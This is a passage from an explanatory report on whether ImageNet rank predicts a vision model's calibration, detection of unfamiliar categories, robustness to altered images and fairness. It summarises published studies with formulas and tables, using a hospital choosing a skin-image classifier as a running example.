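A is still the top answer, so the model's multiple-choice accuracy and rank stay the same. The calculation describes an idealised case. Real post-training has several stages, and comparing chat and base models does not identify which stage caused the damage.

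The chat models in that panel date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about newer models that have had long training with verifiable rewards. The calculation gives no reason to expect such training to repair calibration by itself, because a verifiable reward is also 1 or 0. A developer could reward accurate confidence directly, for example by asking the model to state its confidence and subtracting the Brier score from the reward. The average Brier score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The Olmo 3 release includes models from every stage of one training pipeline, so researchers could use it to test directly how each stage affects calibration.

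For now, benchmark rank and the base model's calibration are not reliable guides to a chat model's calibration, so evaluators have to measure it on the released version. They also have to specify whether they mean the probability the model assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in words, because the two can differ.

### Calibration after transfer

The hospital wants to know how well calibrated a model will be on a new task, after the hospital has added its own classifier. Ericsson and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 14 ResNet-50s on ten of the transfer datasets, both with frozen features and after fine-tuning. They measured it before and after temperature scaling, a simple correction that developers can apply to almost any classifier.

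A classifier's last layer gives each category *k* a score *z*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1. In temperature scaling, researchers leave the trained network unchanged and choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples. A *T* above 1 makes the network less confident. For example, if two categories have scores 2 apart, the leading one gets a probability of 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. Scaling never changes the order of the categories, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

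The table gives rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and calibration, calculated from the published scores. A positive value means that higher-ranked networks were better calibrated. The "top ten" are the networks above 65% on ImageNet. The last two columns give the ECE, in percentage points, of the hospital's two candidates.

| Use of the network | ρ, all 14 | ρ, 13 self-supervised | ρ, top ten | Supervised (place) | SwAV |
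|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 10.3 (8th) | 8.25 |
| Frozen, scaled | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.22 (6th) | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 4.48 (1st) | 4.80 |
| Fine-tuned, scaled | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.90 (3rd) | 1.86 |

Higher-ranked self-supervised networks were generally better calibrated. The supervised network was an exception when its features were frozen. It ranked first on ImageNet, but seven self-supervised networks had a lower calibration error, although BYOL's was only slightly lower. Fine-tuning made the supervised network the best calibrated of the 14. After temperature scaling, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV were again slightly better calibrated than it.

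As with accuracy on new tasks, much of the correlation for frozen networks comes from the weak ones, and it drops from 0.66 to 0.16 among the top ten. The overall trend may simply reflect accuracy. If the networks are all overconfident and about equally confident, those with more right answers will have smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy. The 0.88 correlation for fine-tuned and scaled networks is unlikely to be due to chance, but those ten networks differ by only 0.6 points of calibration error.

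The researchers' figures give little support to their idea that broad attention helps calibration. Across the 14 networks, the rank correlation between breadth of attention and calibration with frozen features is 0.03. InfoMin had the lowest error and the second-narrowest attention, while PIRL had broad attention and the highest error.

For the hospital, temperature scaling matters much more than the choice of network. It cuts the supervised network's calibration error with frozen features from 10.3 points to 2.2, after which the two candidates differ by less than a tenth of a point. But the ten datasets contain images of things like aircraft, food and pets, and a temperature chosen on one set of photographs may be wrong for another clinic's camera or patients.

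### 523 classifiers

The largest comparison does not support a general link between accuracy and calibration. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. Besides ECE, they measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% when confidence carries no information about mistakes and 100% when confidence separates right and wrong predictions perfectly.

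Their stock market example shows how far ECE and AUROC can diverge. One model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because it reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. Another model is right only 40% of the time, and reports 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 40 points, but an investor who acted only on its 60% predictions would never lose. The hospital can refer doubtful cases, so it needs a high AUROC at least as much as a low ECE.

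Over the whole panel, accuracy had a rank correlation of almost zero with ECE and 0.03 with AUROC. But within families of networks that share a basic design, the correlations were often strong, and some were positive and others negative. In this selection, positive values again mean that more accurate models did better.

| Family (number of models) | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and AUROC |
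|---|---|---|
| XCiT (28) | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| XCiT, distilled (28) | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| NFNet (13) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| ViT (31) | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| ResNet (33) | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNet (50) | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| DLA (10) | −0.90 | 0.64 |
| RegNetY (12) | −0.98 | −0.03 |

Accuracy and calibration can be related within a model family even though the pooled correlation is near zero. A buyer who chooses a more accurate XCiT model will probably get better calibration but worse separation of right answers from wrong ones. With DLA, the reverse is likely. Nobody could have known the sign of the correlation for either family without measuring it, and smaller studies of calibration had missed this variation. Some of the extreme correlations in the smallest families, which have only four to six models, will be due to chance, but chance can't explain a correlation of 0.89 across 28 models.

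This also helps reconcile the near-zero correlations with the clear trend among the 14 ResNet-50s. Those networks share one architecture, so they resemble a single family more than a mixed panel, and they include several weak networks. Their calibration was also measured on other datasets rather than on ImageNet.

To isolate the effect of training, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and the same training except for one method. Knowledge distillation gave the largest typical improvement in both AUROC and ECE. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities, either alongside the labels or instead of them. If the teacher assigns a photograph a 70% probability of being a husky and 25% of being a malamute, the student learns that the two are easy to confuse, which it could not learn from the label "husky" alone.

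That can't be the full explanation, because students improved on both measures even when their teacher scored much worse on them. In some cases the teacher was an earlier, larger version of the student, and the student still did better, though this kind of distillation tended to improve only one of the two measures. Galil and colleagues do not determine the cause.

Distillation can also change what rank predicts, even among models with the same design. In the XCiT family, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.68 without distillation and 0.60 with it. Distillation also almost eliminated the correlation between accuracy and calibration.

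Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, did much less. In eight pairs of models from one developer, it raised AUROC by only 0.16 points out of 100, and across all pairs it improved ECE slightly and made AUROC worse. None of the paired comparisons covers self-supervised pretraining, so we can't tell from this study whether the hospital should prefer SwAV.

The best models on both measures were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained with certain recipes. ViTs trained with other recipes had no such advantage, even with a similar amount of data. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes' data, optimisers and image alterations and found no convincing explanation. The successful recipes all used larger batches of images, but the researchers doubt that this could explain such a big gap.

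One comparison from the study resembles the hospital's problem. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer trained without extra data. Suppose a user needs at least 95% of the answers they accept to be correct, and passes the remaining images to a person. ViT-B/32-SAM can meet that standard on almost half of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL can't meet it on even a small share, because some of its most confident predictions are wrong. A user who chose the more accurate network would therefore have to pass every image to a person.

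Temperature scaling usually lowered ECE and raised AUROC. It can raise AUROC because, with more than two categories, changing the temperature can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. It made ECE worse in some models because it minimises the training loss, not ECE. The families mostly kept their order after scaling, but most of the gap between the worst families and the others disappeared, so a poor calibration score often reflects a lack of temperature scaling more than a bad network.

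### Inputs from outside the training categories

So far, every test image has come from a category the model was trained on. A companion study, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 525 classifiers trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, using images from the other categories of ImageNet-21k. AUROC here is the probability that a classifier gives higher confidence to an image from a training category than to one from a new category.

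The researchers first removed categories that overlap with the familiar ones, such as "bear", which includes the familiar "brown bear". For each classifier, they averaged its confidence on 150 images from each remaining category, sorted the categories from lowest confidence to highest, and picked groups of 1,000 categories at eleven levels of difficulty. They then tested the classifier on 50 other images per category. The difficulty of a category is therefore set separately for each classifier. An older test, ImageNet-O, uses images that were hard for a ResNet-50, and that ResNet-50 ranked last of all 525 models on it.

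Accuracy was a fairly good predictor of how well a model detected unfamiliar categories. Its rank correlation with average AUROC was 0.65, and it was between 0.6 and 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels, where every model did badly. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some decline is inevitable when accuracy varies less, but in the same group, the ability to separate right from wrong answers on familiar categories became a better predictor. Its correlation with detecting unfamiliar categories rose from between 0.4 and 0.5 in the full panel to between 0.54 and 0.77. A test of how well confidence tracks ordinary mistakes is therefore more useful for choosing among strong classifiers than another point of accuracy.

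Distillation again gave the largest improvement at most levels. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at the easiest levels, but that result needs caution because the pretraining data included many of the categories that the test treats as unfamiliar. This overlap may also inflate the 0.65, because pretraining on more data usually raises accuracy too.

Even a good detector can fail when an unfamiliar category closely resembles a familiar one. The viceroy butterfly looks almost the same as the monarch, which is among the 1,000 familiar categories, and every model in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance for all models.

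Self-supervision can improve detection without much change in accuracy. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added a self-supervised task to ordinary training with labels. The network learned to name the object in a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, and to tell how far the photograph had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). In a closely related experiment with the same kind of network, the added task raised accuracy only from 94.7% to 95.5%.

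The average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. Better features explain only part of this gain, because the researchers also changed the detector. The baseline uses only the network's highest probability, while the new detector also uses how well the network recognises rotations, which tends to be worse on unfamiliar images.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a much larger difference in a harder test, in which a network trains on a single ImageNet category and must then tell it apart from 29 others. The self-supervised detector reached an AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 56.1% for a supervised one trained to separate the category from a large set of other images. Some of the lead came from an added attention module, but the self-supervised detector still scored 77.9% without it. This test favours self-supervision, because labels provide little information when there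 is only one category to learn.

The hospital's network would be trained on several skin conditions and might then be shown another that looks much like them. The closest of these experiments trained a network on the ten CIFAR-10 categories and tested it on CIFAR-100, small photographs of the same kind from a hundred other categories. Adding the rotation exercise raised the AUROC from 87.2% to 90.9%. But to catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs, the detector would still have had to flag 44.9% of the familiar ones, only slightly fewer than the 45.9% without the exercise.

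## Does rank predict robustness to altered or hostile inputs?

The hospital may test its network on sharp, well-lit photographs, but patients may send dark, blurred or badly framed ones from their phones. Someone might also deliberately alter a photograph to make the network fail. Whether the higher-ranked network performs better on these photographs depends partly on how researchers measure robustness, because the usual measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

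### Three measures of robustness

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on ordinary images and *c* its accuracy on altered ones. The simplest measure is *c* itself. The relative drop is (*a* − *c*)/*a*, the share of its accuracy that the model loses. A third measure, effective robustness, is the one used in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). It is a model's accuracy on altered images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

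effective robustness = *c* − β(*a*).

To find the prediction β(*a*), researchers plot *c* against *a* for a set of baseline models and fit a line. They usually do this in log odds, or logits, so that

logit β(*a*) = *w* × logit(*a*) + *b*,

where *w* and *b* are the fitted slope and intercept.

Here are three invented models, with a baseline of *w* = 1 and *b* = −1:

| Model | Ordinary images | Altered images | Relative drop | Predicted | Effective robustness |
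|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 74% | 17.8% | 76.8% | −2.8 points |
| B | 80% | 68% | 15.0% | 59.5% | +8.5 points |
| C | 50% | 38% | 24.0% | 26.9% | +11.1 points |

Models A, B and C could each be called the most robust of the three. A gets the most altered images right, B loses the smallest share of its accuracy, and C exceeds its predicted accuracy by the most, although it gets most altered images wrong.

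A hospital that knows what kind of bad photographs to expect should look at *c* first, because it is the share of patients with such photographs who get the right diagnosis. The relative drop measures how misleading a test on good photographs would be. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method adds robustness beyond what higher accuracy would bring.

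The choice of robustness measure also affects how to interpret a correlation with rank. A model that is accurate on ordinary images is usually accurate on altered ones too, so rank tends to predict *c*. Effective robustness subtracts the influence of ordinary accuracy, so its correlation with that accuracy is near zero by construction among the baseline models.

### Eleven networks on corrupted images

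*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* compares two supervised ResNet-50s with nine that it calls contrastive, a label it also applies to SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and BYOL. The networks' developers had pretrained all 11 on undamaged ImageNet photographs. The researchers froze the networks and tested them on five other datasets, three of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10), one of cars and one of aircraft. They classified each image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features.

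They then repeated the test with six corruptions. Two change the brightness, replacing each pixel intensity *x* (from 0 to 255) with 255 × (*x*/255)^γ. A γ of 0.2 makes the image much brighter, and a γ of 5 makes it much darker. Two others cut the image into patches and rearrange them, and the last two leave the patches in place but scramble the pixels inside each one. Every image in a dataset gets the same rearrangement.

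In the table, the letters distinguish versions of the same method, and the last column is an average calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Network | ImageNet | Relative drop | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (a) | 76.1% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Supervised (b) | 75.5% | 40.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| SwAV (b) | 74.9% | 34.5% | 40.0% |
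| Barlow Twins | 73.5% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 35.6% | 41.1% |
| SwAV (a) | 72.0% | 33.9% | 39.2% |
| MoCo-v2 (b) | 71.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.0% | 36.5% | 37.6% |
| SimSiam | 68.3% | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| MoCo-v2 (a) | 66.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |

Every contrastive network lost a smaller share of its accuracy than either supervised one. The study does not report how ImageNet rank relates to robustness, but its figures are enough to calculate it. With rank 1 for the highest ImageNet accuracy and for the smallest relative drop, the squared rank differences add up to 362, so

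ρ = 1 − (6 × 362)/(11 × 120) = −0.65.

Networks that ranked higher on ImageNet tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy. Much of this pattern comes from the two supervised networks, which rank first and second on ImageNet and last on robustness. Among the nine contrastive networks, ρ is −0.37, which could easily be chance, and it is only −0.10 without the weaker MoCo-v2.

The result reverses when robustness is measured by accuracy on corrupted images instead of by relative drop. The correlation becomes +0.71 for all 11 networks and +0.87 for the nine contrastive ones. MoCo-v2 (a) has the smallest relative drop in the table but also the lowest accuracy on corrupted images. On cars, its accuracy was already low before corruption, at 13.1%, and fell to 8.3%. Supervised network (a) lost a larger share of its accuracy, falling from 26.8% to 13.1%, but was still more accurate than MoCo-v2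 (a) on the corrupted images.

The researchers acknowledge that the relative drop becomes unreliable when the original accuracies differ too much, so they included some networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. The contrastive networks' advantage mostly remains when the original accuracies are closer. On CIFAR-100, DeepCluster-v2 and supervised network (a) start at 65.0% and 65.1%, and lose 41.1% and 45.3% of that accuracy, respectively. On aircraft, both start at 40.3%, but their drops differ by only one percentage point.

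SwAV (b) and supervised network (a) are closest to the hospital's two candidates. Their accuracy on corrupted images is nearly the same, at 40.0% and 39.8%. SwAV drops less in relative terms mainly because it starts lower, averaging 58.9% on the uncorrupted images compared with 63.0% for the supervised network.

Fine-tuning changes this comparison. After the researchers fine-tuned eight of the networks on the same five datasets, SwAV (b) averaged about 70% on corrupted images, against 65% for the supervised network, and had the smaller relative drop. The researchers used different optimisers for different networks, including these two, which could account for some of the gap. Barlow Twins, one of the more robust networks with frozen features, became the least robust of the eight. Across the eight, ImageNet rank correlates at about −0.4 with robustness on either measure, though with so few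 networks that may be chance.

The brightness changes are the most relevant to a clinic, since phones don't scramble the pixels in a photograph. On those changes alone, the supervised networks lost an average of 16.0% and 12.1% of their accuracy, while the contrastive networks lost between 7.2% and 11.3%. Labels may not fully explain the difference, because the colour distortion in contrastive training usually includes random brightness changes, so these networks had probably already trained on similar changes.

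Vision transformers showed a similar pattern. On all three datasets tested, the self-supervised models DINO and MoCo-v3 had smaller relative drops in accuracy than two supervised transformers. The network pretrained by masked reconstruction had the smallest drop on CIFAR-10, 20.0%, but its accuracy was the lowest on corrupted images because it started from 77.1%, while the others started above 94%.

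### Corrupting the pretraining images instead

The advantage of contrastive learning disappeared when the researchers corrupted the pretraining images. They pretrained a supervised network and MoCo-v2 on shuffled or brightness-distorted photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Across eight settings, MoCo-v2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy. The study reports an average loss of 6.65% for the supervised network, but the eight drops it lists average 11.0%. The supervised network was clearly more robust by either figure. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network lost 16.7%, and four contrastive networks lost between 20.3% and 25.2%.

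Changes to the dataset as a whole, by contrast, reduced MoCo-v2's accuracy less than the supervised network's. When the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 pretraining photographs with computer-generated images, MoCo-v2 lost 0.9% and the supervised network 7.7%. MoCo-v2 also lost less when some ImageNet categories had far more images than others. But it was much less accurate to begin with, at 32.4% compared with 46.4%, and it remained less accurate despite its smaller loss.

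The researchers attribute contrastive learning's trouble with shuffled images to cropping. Matching two random crops of a photograph makes sense only if each crop still looks like part of the scene. After shuffling, a crop has a different arrangement from the whole image. To test this explanation, they cropped the images before shuffling them, which gives every crop the same arrangement. MoCo-v2's average loss on four kinds of shuffling then fell from 22.0% to 6.0%, slightly less than the 7.8% that a supervised network lost under the same procedure. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the order of the two steps changed.

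For robustness to corruption after pretraining, they suggest a different cause. Contrastive training leaves more variety among the features of a category than supervised training does, and some of this variety may help when an image looks unusual. They measured how evenly features spread out by

*U* = −log average of exp(−2‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖²),

where *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the scaled features of two random images and a larger *U* means a more even spread. They then trained supervised ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a small reward or penalty for spreading:

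| Training | Original images | Darkened | Pixels scrambled in patches | Patches rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| Reward for spread | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Penalty for spread | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

The penalised network ranks first on ordinary images by 0.4 points and last on every corruption, by as much as six points. A small change to the loss can evidently alter robustness while barely changing accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish that spread explains the difference between the 11 larger networks, since they differed in many other ways.

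### When accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Images can change through artificial corruption, but also because they come from another year, region or camera. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. When the accuracies were plotted on a scale similar to log odds, the models fell almost exactly on one line for many pairs of datasets.

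*R*² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar test that the line explains. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the region where each did worst. The models included self-supervised networks, transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line. In such cases, rank on the familiar test predicts rank on the unfamiliar one very well, even across training methods.

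Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Imagine two categories as clouds of points with spread σ, centred on μ and −μ in a space with many dimensions. A classifier with weights θ separates them with a flat boundary, and its accuracy is Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now suppose that the unfamiliar data multiplies the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ and shifts the centres by β in a random direction Δ. The new value is

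*z*′ = (α/γ) × *z* + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so their order stays the same.

The theory also implies that the linear fit should fail when the data changes more in some directions than in others, because models that rely on different features will lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. *R*² was only 0.44 with ordinary random noise, but 0.93 with noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs.

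Their most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models must find breast cancer. Its unfamiliar images come from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Among models that were about 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so accuracy on the familiar hospitals could not show which of these models would work at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Stronger alterations of the training images reduced it, which suggests that differences in staining and imaging caused part of the problem.

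In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data. Roughly, a model can use irrelevant details to fit the mislabelled examples, and this does more damage when those details change. Medical labels often contain mistakes, so a hospital can't assume that the two accuracies will rise together.

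### Better training or more familiar images?

A model above the line looks more robust than its accuracy would suggest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that, among the more accurate networks, the main ones clearly above the line had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, though not all networks trained on extra data were above it. This makes it hard to credit the training method for the robustness, because a model with broader training data may have already seen images like those in the test.

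Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of baseline test can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the unfamiliar test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when they predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when they predicted it from accuracy on YFCC images. Each group scored lower on images from the other's training source, which lowered its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and made its actual accuracy look high by comparison.

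Their correction uses both tests. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are a model's accuracies on them, the prediction becomes

logit β(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *w*₁ × logit(*a*₁) + *w*₂ × logit(*a*₂) + *b*,

which is a plane instead of a line. For models trained on captioned images from LAION, another web collection, the average effective robustness over four unfamiliar tests fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of ImageNet's categories, the single test explained 28% of the variation in accuracy and the two tests together explained 94%.

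This is strong evidence that the training data, rather than learning from captions itself, produced most of the apparent robustness. The extra accuracy is still just as useful. A released LAION model scored 38.9 points higher on sketches than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. The surplus vanished when the prediction used both tests, but someone who needs to identify sketches would still get those 38.9 points and would not have expected them from the ImageNet ranking.

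Shi and colleagues can apply the correction only where they know what a model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. After the correction, models trained with both captions and a self-supervised task kept an average advantage of 3.2 points. This may be an effect of training method, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion because the self-supervised task also alters the training images.

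Broad pretraining helps with some changes to inputs much more than others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with a line fitted to 78 models trained only on ImageNet. Some pretrained models were far above the line on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, none was more than 1.80 points above it, even though the largest had a billion weights and had been pretrained on two billion captioned images.

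The paper uses a model with one layer of weights to explain why pretraining helps with some changes in the input but not others. If the fine-tuning examples never vary in some direction, training can't change the weights in that direction, so they keep their pretrained values. In every direction where the examples do vary, training ends at the same weights wherever it starts. Pretraining should therefore help with things that the fine-tuning data lacks, such as night photographs when it contains only daytime ones, but not with a misleading pattern that the data contains.

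Their experiments on ImageNet are consistent with this. Pretrained models did much better on upside-down images and on images with a new colour tint. Pretraining gave almost no benefit when a tint was correlated with particular categories during fine-tuning but not afterwards. If most of the hospital's melanoma photographs came from one camera, a better pretrained network would probably still learn to recognise the camera. Cleaner examples could help more. In a test on hair colour, Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust model by fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced photographs than by fine-tuning on an entire large dataset of celebrity photographs.

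### Hard photographs and deliberate attacks

The term "adversarial example" can refer to a difficult photograph or a deliberately altered one, but the two relate to accuracy very differently. ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs that its makers selected because models misclassified them. In a gradient-based attack, someone uses the network's own calculations to find a small change to an image that makes the network fail.

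Ren and colleagues tested 63 image models that had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were nearly always more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs (rank correlation 0.979), but tended to be less accurate under attack (−0.418). With 63 models, the negative correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Gaussian theory may explain the contrast. ImageNet-A contains the same photographs for every model, so it resembles a change in a fixed direction. An attacker chooses a new direction for each model to make the term θ·Δ as harmful as possible. Miller and colleagues note that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack depending on how they were trained. The negative sign may come from adversarial training itself, if models trained on stronger attacks lost more ordinary accuracy.

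Every model in that panel had adversarial training, so the correlation of −0.418 is close to a within-method correlation. The hospital can't use it to predict whether SwAV or the supervised network would better resist an attack, and neither is likely to resist much without adversarial training. Language models also face deliberate attacks, but the attackers usually try to get past a refusal rather than cause a wrong label.

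### Larger models and broader data

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) provides an unusually clean comparison of training method and data. Goyal, Duval and colleagues trained one large architecture, with 693 million weights, in several ways. They then fine-tuned each version on ImageNet and tested it, without further training, on harder or altered images, including ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs.

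| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 82.1% | 21.6% | 27.7% | 44.1% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 82.9% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 44.7% |
| SwAV, larger ImageNet collection | 83.9% | 37.8% | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| SwAV, a billion Instagram images | 84.5% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 54.3% |

The first two rows use the same architecture and pretraining photographs but different training methods. SwAV gained 0.8 points on ImageNet, 6.4 on ImageNet-A and 4.3 on sketches, but only 0.6 on ObjectNet. Pretraining SwAV on Instagram photographs instead of ImageNet added more on all three harder tests, including 15.6 points on ImageNet-A. The four versions rank in the same order on ImageNet as on each harder test, but a lead of a point or two on ImageNet does little to predict the size of the lead on the others.

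ImageNet accuracy predicts robustness less reliably when the networks differ in architecture as well as training method. Goyal and colleagues tested nine networks. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy, calculated from their scores, is 0.95 for ImageNet-A and 0.90 for sketches. But SimCLR-v2 and BYOL both scored 83.5% on ImageNet, and they scored 35.2% and 43.0% on ImageNet-A. The DINO transformer had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine but beat the supervised network on sketches by 5.6 points.

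Newer models show the same dependence on the kind of change. DINOv3's developers tested it in 2025 against eight other large models, using linear classifiers trained on ImageNet. Five of the nine learned from images alone or were distilled from several models, and four learned with text. These correlations are calculated from the published scores, with a positive value meaning that higher-ranked models were more robust:

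| Altered or difficult images | ρ with ImageNet accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.97 | PEcore and SigLIP 2 |
| Sketches | 0.95 | PEcore |
| ImageNet-A | 0.85 | PEcore |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | PEcore |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.63 | DINOv3 |

Rank predicts accuracy on renditions and sketches very well, even across training methods. It predicts robustness to common corruptions less well, and these are the closest of the tests to a bad phone photograph. With nine models, the correlation of 0.63 could be due to chance, and it falls to 0.47 without Franca, the weakest model on both tests. DINOv3 came third on ImageNet and had the lowest corruption error, 19.6. SigLIP 2 was second on ImageNet but sixth on corruptions, with an error of 30.0, while the older DINOv2 was seventh on ImageNet and third on corruptions, with 24.1. The models differ in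 size and training data, so these results can't isolate the effect of learning without labels. Someone choosing between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 for damaged photographs would do better to compare them on such photographs than to rely on SigLIP 2's 0.7-point lead on ImageNet.

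## Does rank predict equal treatment of different groups?

The hospital's patients differ in skin tone, age and sex, and a network with good average accuracy can still perform poorly for one of these groups. Whether networks with higher ImageNet ranks tend to be fairer depends on the training data and on the measure of fairness. Measures calculated from the same predictions sometimes rank networks in opposite orders.

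### Gaps, harmful labels and associations

The most direct measure of equal treatment is the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Some researchers instead report the worst-served group's accuracy. A network can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. If a new network raises accuracy from 60% to 70% for one group and from 70% to 90% for another, the worst-served group gains 10 points, but the gap doubles to 20.

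A second approach counts harmful labels, such as how often a classifier gives a photograph of a person the name of an animal.

Researchers can also look for bias in the features before anyone adds a classifier. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. For an image with features *w*, they compute

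*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*),

where *a* runs over images of one attribute, such as careers, and *b* over images of another, such as family life. The effect size for two groups of images *X* and *Y*, such as men and women, is

*d* = [average *s*(*x*) − average *s*(*y*)] / standard deviation of *s* over both groups.

A positive *d* here means that photographs of men are closer to career images, relative to family images, than photographs of women are. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the images between *X* and *Y* and count how often the shuffled difference exceeds the real one. An association in the features does no harm by itself, but a classifier built on those features may learn it.

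### One large architecture, two methods and two sources of photographs

Goyal and colleagues ran fairness tests on the 693-million-weight networks from their robustness study and on a larger network with ten billion weights. For each of 2,982 photographs of people, they searched about 24,000 other faces for the one with the most similar features, then checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. The table shows how often the genders matched.

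| Pretraining | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, linear | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 82.1% | 80.6% | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24.3 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 82.9% | 78.4% | 62.1% | 93.0% | 30.9 |
| SwAV, a billion Instagram images | 84.5% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9.4 |
| The same, ten billion weights | 85.8% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 95.8% | 1.9 |

How well ImageNet rank agrees with fairness depends on the ImageNet score used. The rank correlation between higher ImageNet accuracy and a smaller gender gap is 0.8 for fine-tuned accuracy and 0 for linear evaluation. Linear evaluation is the closer match because the face search also uses frozen features, but with only four networks, neither correlation is strong evidence.

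For women with darker skin, the SwAV network trained on ImageNet found a matching face 50.3% of the time, which is about what random choice would achieve because nearly half the faces in the searched collection are women's. The ten-billion-weight network reached 90.3%.

For the harmful-label test, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every network on the same set of labelled images. They then recorded each network's top five labels for each face, ignoring any with less than 10% confidence, and compared four groups defined by gender and lighter or darker skin. "Person label" below means "face" or "people".

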